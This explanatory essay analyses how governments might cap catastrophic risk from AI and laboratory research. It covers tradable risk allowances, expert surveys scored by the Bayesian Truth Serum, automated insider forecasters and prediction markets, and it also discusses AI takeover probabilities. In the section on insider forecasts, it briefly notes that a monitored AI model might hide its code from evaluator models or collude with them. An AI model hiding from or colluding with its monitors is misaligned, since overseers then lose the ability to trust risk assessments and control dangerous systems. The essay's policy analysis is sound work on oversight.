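The highest charge in the table is 8,000 times the lowest, and none of the charges accounts for future generations. People who would never agree on which row to use might still agree that a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year is too high.

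Setting a cap still involves valuing the catastrophe because, as Weitzman points out, finding the right quantity takes the same information as finding the right price. Once trading starts, anyone can work out the implied value from the allowance price. If an allowance for a one-in-a-million risk sells for $1 million, laboratories are spending up to $1 million to avoid each unit of risk, as if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A government that thinks the true loss is larger has issued too many allowances.

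The loss would also be irreversible. A government that sets a pollution tax too low will see too much pollution and can raise the tax the next year. Its mistakes can average out over many years, but an extinction would leave no later years to make up for it. The mistake could also be large. Suppose the first unit of risk cost $9 million to remove and each further unit cost only $2,000 more than the one before. The regulator would still expect a $10 million charge to leave a total of 1,000 in a million. But if safety work cost $1 million more per unit than expected, the laboratories would do none of it, and the total would stay at 1,500. That would be the right outcome if a catastrophe cost $10 trillion, but a terrible one if it cost a hundred times as much. Weitzman thought planners would often prefer quantities because they are better for avoiding very bad mistakes.

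A cap also does better than a charge if the cost of safety work and the harm from risk tend to be high at the same time. A charge lets laboratories do less safety work when it becomes expensive, which might be when it matters most. During a race between AI companies, for instance, delays for safety testing cost more, and assessors who cannot keep up may miss new dangers, so each unit of assessed risk could represent more actual risk. A cap is also favoured when projects make one another more dangerous, because each project then adds more harm than the last, which makes b positive.

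The case for a charge is therefore strongest for accidents whose damage a government can value and repair, such as a laboratory leak that costs a few billion dollars. For extinction, an error in the charge could matter far more than the savings in Weitzman's formula.

### Deriving a tolerable level of risk

The number of allowances does not have to be an arbitrary round figure. Jones models how much a society should spend to reduce a one-time risk of extinction from AI, assuming that AI development goes ahead. It should keep spending until one more dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety. This leads to the following condition:

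s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk that remains. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. V is the value of a person's remaining life, divided by what they consume in a year. If an average American's remaining life is valued at $10 million, V is about 180. If δ is 1 percent and η is only 0.01, the right-hand side is 1.8 percent, so spending nearly 2 percent of GDP would be worthwhile even if nobody cared about future generations.

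In Jones's full model, the risk would be 1 percent over a decade if nobody spent anything to reduce it, and no amount of money could remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That leaves a risk of 0.67 percent over the decade, or about 670 in a million a year. A regulator who accepted the model could issue about 670 one-in-a-million allowances a year.

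| Assumption changed | Best spending, as a share of GDP | Risk left over the decade | Matching number of allowances a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% | 670 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 390 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 1,200 |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% | 930 |
| Future people count for as many as are alive today | 29.5% | 0.56% | 560 |

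The last column shows a problem with using the model to set a cap. The regulator would issue more allowances if AI were more dangerous to begin with, because society in the model can spend money on safety but cannot postpone or cancel a project. A cap can postpone or cancel projects, so Jones's figure is better suited to deciding how much safety work is worth paying for than to deciding which projects should go ahead.

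The results also depend heavily on guesses about how well safety spending works. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. If the starting risk were 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent, spending nothing would be best. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI, a charge on an input, and spend the revenue on safety research.

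### One percent a month for each company

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project based its example of a 1 percent monthly ceiling on what the United States could achieve on its own. The calculation covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding until it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. At full speed, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. With risk limits, the United States might lower that chance to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. A 40 percent chance spread evenly over three companies and 18 months comes to about 0.9 percent per company per month. If safety measures stretched the period to 30 months, the same total would allow about 0.6 percent per company per month.

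A 1 percent monthly risk of causing a catastrophe is about 11 percent a year for a single company. For three independent companies, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe within a year would be 1 − 0.99<sup>36</sup>, or about 30 percent, and for ten it would be about 70 percent. A limit per company therefore does not cap the total, because each new company is allowed the same risk as the others. Under a cap with tradable allowances, a fourth company would have to buy allowances from the other three or wait.

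The proposal calls its example of 1 percent a month "enormously high" and compares it with the Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic aircraft failure. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the FAA limit, for an outcome far worse than a plane crash. The proposal nevertheless says that even 1 percent might be extremely hard to achieve while AI is improving so quickly.

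They also have doubts about the method. The limit only works if the assessors' numbers are accurate, and companies would press the assessors for low ones. A government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Monthly limits might also do little for safety research that takes years to produce benefits. If the scheme worked badly, it could displace simpler rules that are harder to game.

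By December the group had moved further from the idea. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, favours limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research, and refers to a recent post in which the group argues against risk-based pacing for now. He still wants governments to be able to block dangerous models, but expects disputes over those decisions because the science of risk assessment is immature.

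*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests using a risk limit less directly. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would make a model exceed that level, and rely mostly on tests for those capabilities. According to the paper, regulators are the most legitimate people to define the acceptable risk.

### Can a government promise both safety and speed?

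A strict ceiling on risk may delay AI development by years. Gan asks when a government can promise to enforce such a ceiling without letting development fall too far behind.

In his model, a laboratory divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI models more capable, and researching safety. Its computing power doubles every six months. Operating a powerful AI model is dangerous, and so is each step to a stronger one, but safety knowledge reduces both dangers. The government does not know how productive safety research will be. It promises to keep the hazard below 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would if development went at full speed.

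Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling. The laboratory would have to halve this hazard almost six times to get below the ceiling. In Gan's central scenario, each halving would take 2.9 months even if all computing power went into safety research, and the whole reduction would take at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the 18 it would need at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as in the central scenario, no rule could get the hazard below the ceiling within those 30 months.

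Gan looks for a plan that comes close to this minimum. The laboratory spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This plan keeps both promises as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the central scenario. That threshold is within 21 percent of the minimum that any rule needs. At the threshold, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the central scenario.

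Under this plan, customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If the government could be sure that safety research was at least as productive as in the central scenario, another version of the plan would leave the same 8 percent risk, and customers would lose only 4.1 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be very valuable to customers.

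The results depend on early safety research remaining useful for later models. If half of that knowledge became obsolete, the plan would need safety research to be 2.2 times as productive as the minimum, rather than 1.21 times.

The percentages also rest on judgments rather than measurements. Gan takes the 75 percent, the 18 months and the permitted delay from the AI Futures Project, and derives the productivity of safety research from its estimate that risk limits could reduce the danger to 40 percent. He notes that other forecasters put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower risk would leave the 57 and 69 percent thresholds unchanged, because he would lower the ceiling in proportion, but it would change the remaining risk. In a companion paper on who should pay for safety research, *Safety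 Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that one policy would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if AI is less dangerous to begin with.

The model has the trade-off that Weitzman described. Under a ceiling on risk, the delay varies. If safety research were half as productive as in the central scenario, Gan's ceiling would delay development by 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, the delay would be 52 months. Rules that fix how much computing power goes to each use have known delays, but the risk varies. If safety research achieved nothing, one such rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory would spend longer operating dangerous models.

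Under Gan's ceilings, a company that stayed far below its limit could not sell the difference, so it would gain nothing from being safer than required. A monthly ceiling also limits the total risk only loosely. A hazard of 4.92 percent a month for 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, although the risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the hazard stays below the ceiling most of the time. He points out that a budget for the whole period would limit the total directly. Tradable allowances could serve as such a budget. If a regulator issued 100,000 one-in-a-million allowances to cover all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would stay just under 10 percent, however companies divided them up.

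### Too many allowances in Europe

A cap can also fail because the regulator issues more allowances than participants need, as happened in the European carbon market in 2005. Governments had little reliable data on emissions and used companies' forecasts, which were too high. In spring 2006, the first audited figures showed that factories and power plants had emitted less than their allowances permitted. The price of an allowance fell from about €30 to less than half that within weeks. Companies could not keep their spare allowances for the next trading period, which began in 2008, so by the end of 2007 an allowance cost a few cents.

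Later allowances did not expire in this way, but a second surplus built up after the 2008 financial crisis. Industry produced less while the cap stayed the same, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 there were about two billion spare allowances, more than a year's worth of emissions, and the price was around €5. The EU first postponed the sale of 900 million allowances. In 2019 it opened a reserve that automatically holds back allowances when the surplus is large and releases some when it is small. The EU also made the cap fall faster each year. In 2023 the price briefly passed €100.

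In a market for research risk, the assessors could cause a similar collapse. Suppose laboratories need 1,500 allowances and the regulator has issued 1,000. If the assessors halve all their estimates, the laboratories need only 750, and the price falls to zero. Even if the new estimates are right, each remaining unit of risk still does as much expected harm as before, but nobody has a financial reason to remove it. If the new estimates are too low, the laboratories may abandon safety work that is badly needed. Europe's carbon market, which was prone to surpluses, ran for 14 years before it had an automatic reserve, and the delay was tolerable because a few years of excess emissions do limited damage.

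Letting companies save allowances for later years helps keep the price from collapsing. Weitzman compares saving and borrowing with a charge and with a separate cap for each year, in a model where companies can borrow allowances from the following year and know their future costs perfectly. When harm rises in proportion to risk, saving and borrowing do better than separate yearly caps but worse than a charge. In the earlier example, if the cost surprises in two successive years are independent, a charge beats two separate caps by $100 million, and saving and borrowing beat them by $50 million. When the risk is of a catastrophe, however, a regulator may not want companies to save allowances and use them all in one dangerous year.

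### Price floors and ceilings

A regulator can combine a cap with limits on the price. It refuses to sell allowances below a minimum price (the floor) and sells extra ones if the price reaches a maximum (the ceiling). California's carbon market has both. The table uses the earlier example, in which the regulator expects a price of $10 million, but the cost of removing a unit of risk may turn out to be $1 million lower or higher.

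| Rule | If safety work is cheaper than expected | If safety work costs more than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 | Price of $9 million, total risk of 1,000 in a million | Price of $11 million, total risk of 1,000 in a million |
| Charge of $10 million | Total risk of 900 in a million | Total risk of 1,100 in a million |
| Cap of 1,000 with a floor of $9.5 million and a ceiling of $10.5 million | Price of $9.5 million, total risk of 950 in a million | Price of $10.5 million, total risk of 1,050 in a million |

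If each unit of risk does $10 million of harm, the plain cap wastes $50 million on average and the combination wastes $12.5 million. Weitzman credits the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence with showing in 1976 that a well-designed combination does better than a pure charge or a pure cap, because each is a special case of the combination.

The floor is easier to defend than the ceiling when the harm is catastrophic. It keeps safety work profitable if the regulator has issued too many allowances, and it can only reduce the total risk. At the ceiling price, the regulator would have to sell as many allowances as companies wanted, so the total risk would exceed the cap just when demand for risky research was highest. The regulator could prevent this by limiting the number of extra allowances. If the regulator in the example set aside 50 to sell at $10.5 million each and let the price rise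 freely once they were gone, the total assessed risk could never exceed 1,050 in a million.

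## Estimating risk from assessors, experts and insiders

Trading sets the price of an allowance, but a laboratory cannot work out how many allowances it needs until someone estimates its project's risk.

The laboratory usually knows most about the danger, because it has seen the unpublished test results and the near-accidents and knows what it plans to do next. It also has the most reason to understate the danger. If an allowance for a one-in-a-million risk costs $1 million, lowering the estimate by 50 in a million saves the laboratory $50 million. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, questioned 166 experts, who generally agreed that AI companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit, and that reliable methods for estimating the risks are lacking. An outside assessor has less reason to understate the danger but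 sees less of the evidence.

### Multiplying the steps to a disaster

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks a disaster that nobody has observed into steps that are easier to study. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method rose to prominence during the Apollo space program, and nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core. The assessor lists the sequences of events that could lead to a disaster. For each sequence, she estimates the chance of each event given that the earlier ones have happened, multiplies these chances together, and then estimates how much harm the sequence would do.

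The table applies this to a year of work on a more transmissible flu virus, with invented figures.

| Event | Chance, given the events above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A worker is exposed to the virus | 2% | 20,000 in a million |
| The exposure causes an infection | 10% | 2,000 in a million |
| The worker goes home before anyone notices | 20% | 400 in a million |
| The infection starts a pandemic | 25% | 100 in a million |

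If theft of the virus adds another 20 in a million to the risk, the project needs 120 allowances. If a pandemic would kill ten million people, the project causes 1,200 statistical deaths. The laboratory can also use the calculation to decide where to spend money. Daily testing that halved the chance of an infected worker going home unnoticed would reduce the number of allowances needed to 70 and save $50 million.

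Errors in the four chances multiply too. If each chance could be three times too high or too low, the true risk of the first sequence could be anywhere from about 1 to 8,100 in a million. COSPAR's contamination budget relied on the same kind of multiplication and failed for this reason. Any sequence that the assessor doesn't think of also adds nothing to the estimated risk.

AI is harder to assess than a power grid, whose risk of failure engineers can calculate from the failure rates of its generators and cables. An AI model does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and it may fail in new ways while running. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore start from a list of the system's characteristics, including its capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors consider each characteristic in turn, holding the others fixed, and ask what harm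 would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly be. They include harm from the system doing a task too well and harm from its mistakes. They then trace how the harm would spread, and record their assumptions so that others can challenge them.

The result is a broad band for likelihood and another for severity, each often spanning a factor of ten. A band represents the uncertainty more honestly than a precise figure, but a band from 100 to 1,000 in a million means a bill of $100 million to $1 billion. A regulator could charge for the top of the band, which would reward developers for producing evidence that narrows it. Ordinary safety tests would not be enough, because they set only a lower bound on what a model can do. If testers fail to make a model help with a weapon, someone more skilled may still succeed.

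Where there are no records of past failures, risk estimates have to come from expert judgment. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. A developer would owe allowances only for its share of the 1.2-percentage-point increase. But nobody can check these forecasts soon enough to reward the experts who made accurate ones.

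### A fee set by survey

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a way to pay experts for honest estimates without waiting for a disaster. AI developers are judgment-proof against the worst outcomes because nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe, so he would have the government collect a fee beforehand and act as insurer of last resort.

His AI Disaster Insurance Program would be compulsory for developers of models trained with effective compute above a threshold. Effective compute is the number of operations multiplied by a government agency's estimate of the algorithms' efficiency. The estimate is included because a fixed limit on computing power allows more dangerous models every year as algorithms improve. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, which Trout recommends basing on the run's effective compute.

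An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would decide how bad each disaster would be, and the probabilities would come from a survey. Trout gives no figures, but if the agency valued a disaster at $10 trillion and the survey estimate was a 50 in a million chance for a run of a given size, the fee would be $500 million. A regulator using a cap instead of a fee could use the same survey to decide how many allowances each run needs.

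The agency would repeat the survey regularly, perhaps once a year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys. Most respondents would be independent experts, but developers would answer too. A developer would have to take part in the latest survey before training a new frontier model, and might get a small discount for taking part in several. In Trout's sample question, respondents would estimate how likely a particular disaster is within a set period if a developer trains an AI model with a given amount of computing power.

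Trout criticizes the American indemnity scheme for nuclear plants because it set fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so operators could not lower their fees by running a plant more carefully. His sample question has a similar weakness because it mentions only computing power. A careful developer and a careless one would get the same estimate if their runs used the same amount. The survey would also have to ask about each developer's safeguards.

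The fees would help pay for safety research. Under a matching rule called quadratic financing, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $16 million, with the government adding $12 million. If a single developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The rule favors research that many developers need but none would fund alone.

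### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Trout's survey relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. The score has two parts:

- The information score is ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share) for the answer the respondent chose. It is positive if the answer turns out to be more common than people predicted.
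- The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and falls below zero as the prediction gets worse.

Suppose an agency asks 100 experts whether a planned training run carries a risk above 100 in a million. If the risk is high, 60 of them will have seen warning signs in their own work, and if it is low, 20 will have. Beforehand, everyone considers the two cases equally likely. An expert who has seen warning signs thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the risk is high and predicts that 50 percent of the experts will answer yes. An expert who has seen none thinks the chance is one in three and predicts that 33 percent will answer yes.

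If the risk is in fact high and everyone is honest, the scores are as follows. The average predictions are geometric means, so they do not add up to 100 percent.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 42.5% | +0.34 | −0.02 | +0.32 |
| No | 40% | 56.1% | −0.34 | −0.15 | −0.49 |

An expert who has seen warning signs does not know which case is true. Allowing for both, she expects an information score of +0.11 if she answers yes and −0.19 if she answers no. An expert who has seen none expects −0.28 if she answers yes and +0.05 if she answers no. The honest answer has the higher expected score because each expert's own experience is evidence of what the others have seen, so each expects her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts.

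As *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains, the method needs no objective answer, so the agency could pay everyone as soon as the survey closed. It could also pay more per point to encourage more careful research. *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found that the method made people more honest in large online surveys where the researchers knew how honest answers should be distributed. However, those respondents did not stand to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by telling the truth, as some of the people the agency surveys might.

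### Collusion and shared mistakes

A developer that reports a high risk may raise its own fee. Trout suggests either making the survey payments very large or leaving out a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. If its answers are left out, a developer can't lower its own fee by understating the risk, but it can raise its competitors' fees by overstating it. The survey would therefore still need large payments or a large majority of independent experts.

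Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose that 20 of the 60 experts who have seen warning signs work for developers and agree to answer no. They also correctly predict that 40 percent of the panel will answer yes. The colluders score +0.03 each, and the 40 experts who honestly report warning signs score −0.04. Each colluder would have scored +0.32 by being honest, so at $100,000 a point, each gives up about $29,000 for the chance to cut a fee of $500 million. Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and limit developers to a small part of the panel.

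The scoring also depends on conditions that a panel of AI experts may not meet. The proof in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and then receive independent evidence. According to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), Prelec found that the advantage of honesty shrinks toward zero when the distribution of opinions is already public. Trout would forbid participants to survey experts just before the official survey, but researchers already publish surveys of opinion on AI risk.

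Even an honest panel can be wrong if its members share a mistake. The Bayesian Truth Serum could not detect that mistake, because it compares answers only with other answers.

### Forecasts made inside the laboratories

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes that a government agency or contractor build several forecasting systems from frontier AI models, so that risk estimates depend less on what developers choose to reveal. These "evaluators" would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each would independently forecast the chance of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the laboratory carried on as planned.

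Abaluck wants the forecasts to be as precise as contracts on a prediction market. In his example, the condition is that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. The event to be forecast is an incident that kills at least a million people anywhere in the world by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause. The evaluators would also forecast more frequent events, such as release dates and minor security failures, so that the agency could check their accuracy.

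If the forecast rose above a set level, the laboratory would have to stop developing more advanced models during an audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed lower for a fixed period. Abaluck leaves most of the thresholds for later study, but says that a risk above 10 percent of extinction within a year would require immediate action. If there were several risks, the regulator might use the largest. This would be a poor rule for counting allowances, because ten separate risks of 1 percent would count as 1 percent.

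To protect trade secrets, the evaluators would run without an outgoing network connection. They would release only probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations. Laboratories that hid information could lose permission to train or release frontier models, and their staff could face criminal charges. An AI model might also hide its code from the evaluators or collude with them. The agency would use evaluators from different sources and keep their identities secret, but Abaluck doubts that anyone could prevent such evasion entirely.

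When Abaluck wrote in June 2026, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) still outperformed the best AI models. Within weeks, several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts made in 2024.

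The proposal depends on conditional questions, which remain harder. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialists still consider AI worse than top superforecasters at answering them. He adds that even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose a company would release GPT-7 without extra safeguards only if its tests had found nothing alarming. The forecast risk after such a release would be low, but that would not show that the safeguards were unnecessary. Abaluck accepts that regulators want to know how much each policy would change the risk, and says his forecasts can show only that some action is needed.

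### How far careful forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly measured the disagreement over AI risk. In 2022 it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters and paid them to persuade one another. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2023), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) adds a survey from May and June 2026, and its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a public dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, which have no access to the laboratories' secrets.

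| Forecasters | Event caused by AI before 2100 | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 3% |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 0.12% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 20% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Death of over 10% of humanity | 10% |
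| Four AI models, September 2026 | Death of at least 10% of humanity | 12.3% |

The two groups' estimates in 2023 differed by a factor of 167. If they disagreed as much about a single project, one would assign it 100 allowances and the other nearly 17,000. The worried group started at 25 percent and the skeptics at 0.10 percent, and discussion hardly narrowed the gap, although both could summarize each other's arguments well. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried experts started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. The groups nearly agreed about the next thousand years, putting the chance of a very bad outcome from AI in that period at 30 and 40 percent.

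Survey estimates differ partly because surveys define catastrophe differently. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030, but a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The AI models on the institute's dashboard estimate only a 0.01 percent chance, or 100 in a million, that AI kills a tenth of humanity within 12 months. If that were right, all the world's AI projects together would need 100 allowances for this kind of catastrophe, so a cap of 1,000 would have no effect.

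Forecasters' past accuracy does not show whose risk estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored answers to the 38 questions from 2022 that had been settled. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and accuracy showed no clear relationship with beliefs about long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the past 18 months, with superforecasters underestimating progress the most and company leaders overestimating it only slightly. Since experts consider rapid progress about five times as dangerous as slow progress, people who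 expect too little progress probably also underestimate the danger.

### Can such numbers guide policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgment. Insurers have records of many similar drivers. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate the frequency of large ones. There are no comparable cases and no such theory for extinction by AI, so forecasters have only their judgment to rely on.

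They argue that a good record on other questions would not help, because it is almost no evidence of how well someone judges very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one who reports it and one who never answers below 1 percent. Telling the two apart with 95 percent confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. In an allowance market, a project with a risk of one in a million would have to buy 10,000 allowances instead of one if the second forecaster estimated its risk.

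Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on moral grounds that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions must be able to justify the risk estimates behind them. They suspect these estimates are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development.

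The usual reply is that a government cannot avoid making an estimate, since any decision implies one. The flu experiment described earlier was worth $200 million but might cause a pandemic costing $100 billion. Allowing it makes sense only if the risk is below 0.2 percent, and banning it only if the risk is above that. A regulator that names no number and charges nothing is treating the risk as zero. One reader of the essay similarly objected that the uncertain risk could be high as well as low, so policies should work well in either case.

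This reply shows that some estimate is unavoidable, but not that it can be precise enough to set a price. A regulator can permit or ban the flu experiment by deciding only whether the risk is above or below 0.2 percent, but charging for it requires a specific figure, and the charge could differ more than a hundredfold between the low and high ends of expert opinion. The objection is weaker for laboratory accidents, because records of exposures and infections can support at least the first steps of the calculation.

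Forecasters agree more about smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 percent, that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging estimates of doom is useful, but notes that smaller losses are observable and may be informative about larger ones. They may not be very informative, since the best short-term question that Rosenberg and colleagues found, whether independent testers would find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030, was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups in their study.

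## Using prediction markets to produce the estimate

A regulator could use the price in a prediction market as a project's assessed risk. Traders can act on new evidence about the project as soon as it appears, whereas a panel of experts might give an estimate only once a year.

### How a subsidized market follows the news

Few people would want to bet on the safety of a single laboratory, so a trader who knew something might find nobody to trade with. A sponsor, such as the regulator, can get around this by funding an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price given by a formula. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes a formula that suits this purpose. The program sells "yes" shares, which pay $1 if the event happens, and "no" shares, which pay $1 if it does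 not. The price of a yes share is:

price = e<sup>Y/b</sup> ÷ (e<sup>Y/b</sup> + e<sup>N/b</sup>)

Y and N are the numbers of yes and no shares sold so far, plus a starting number that the sponsor picks to set the opening price. The sponsor also chooses b, the liquidity parameter. The larger b is, the more shares a trader has to buy to move the price. A trader who moves the price from p to r makes the following profit, where a negative number is a loss:

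- b × ln(r ÷ p) if the event happens
- b × ln((1 − r) ÷ (1 − p)) if it does not

On average, she earns most by moving the price to exactly what she believes the probability is.

Suppose b is $1 million, and a contract on whether a laboratory will report an accidental infection this year opens at 1 percent. An engineer learns that an air filter has failed and thinks the chance is now 2 percent. She buys about 703,000 yes shares for $10,152, which moves the price to 2 percent. The laboratory then replaces the filter, and a second trader lowers the price to 1.5 percent.

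| | If there is an infection | If there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer, who moved the price from 1% to 2% | +$693,000 | −$10,200 |
| Second trader, who moved it from 2% to 1.5% | −$288,000 | +$5,100 |
| Sponsor | −$405,000 | +$5,100 |

The sponsor's gain or loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, however many people trade in between, so it knows its maximum loss in advance. According to *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008), the maximum is b × ln(n) for n outcomes that are initially equally likely, which is $693,000 for a yes-or-no contract that opens at 50 percent. *LOPMM* (2026) gives a formula for any opening price. For a contract that opens at 1 percent, the sponsor could lose up to b × ln(100), or $4.6 million, if an infection happened and traders had become certain of it beforehand. If there was no infection, it could lose only about $10,000. A sponsor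 that believed its own opening price would therefore expect an average loss of at most $56,000.

This subsidy pays traders for information. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* shows that a trader's expected profit from learning something equals b times the amount of information, so b should be larger for more important questions. If the engineer is right about the 2 percent, her expected profit is $3,900.

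The payment almost vanishes at the probabilities that matter for allowances. With the same b, a trader who discovered that a project's risk was 200 in a million rather than 100 would expect to earn $39. To make the discovery worth $1 million to her, the sponsor would have to raise b to $26 billion, and could lose $238 billion if the catastrophe happened. (A price that takes so little money to move would also be easy to manipulate.)

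Hanson's rule would also help an assessor who breaks a disaster into steps, because a bet on one event given a second event leaves the probability of the second unchanged. For example, a virologist could bet on whether an infected worker would start a pandemic without changing the engineer's estimate of how likely an infection is.

### Harm if the project goes ahead

A regulator needs the estimate before the project starts, and the project may never start. Traders can therefore bet on the harm that will occur if the project goes ahead. If it does not, the exchange cancels the trades and refunds the money.

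Even a perfectly accurate price of this kind can mislead, for the same reason that the conditional forecasts about GPT-7 can. Suppose traders think the next government is equally likely to regulate laboratories loosely or strictly, and that a project would raise the chance of a pandemic by 0.1 percentage points in either case.

| | Loose regulation | Strict regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the project goes ahead | 90% | 10% |
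| Chance of a pandemic from any laboratory, without the project | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a pandemic from any laboratory, with the project | 2.1% | 0.5% |

The project should need 1,000 allowances, each covering a one-in-a-million risk. But the contract on a pandemic if the project goes ahead should trade at 1.94 percent, and the one on a pandemic if it does not should trade at 0.56 percent. A regulator who took the difference of 1.38 percentage points as the project's effect would demand 13,800 allowances. Most of the difference arises because the project is more likely to go ahead if regulation is loose, and loose regulation also raises the risk of a pandemic in other ways.

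The contract could instead count only pandemics that start in this laboratory. That would fix the error in the example, but somebody would have to trace the outbreak to its source, and the contract would leave out the project's indirect harms, such as prompting rivals to hurry.

The blogger Dynomight objects to conditional markets more generally in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. (Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to choose policies with such markets.) Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on heads for each coin, the coin with the higher price gets flipped, and everyone who bet on the other gets a refund. A should have the higher price, but B is the better bet because if other traders find out that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the refund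 will protect anyone who bought it.

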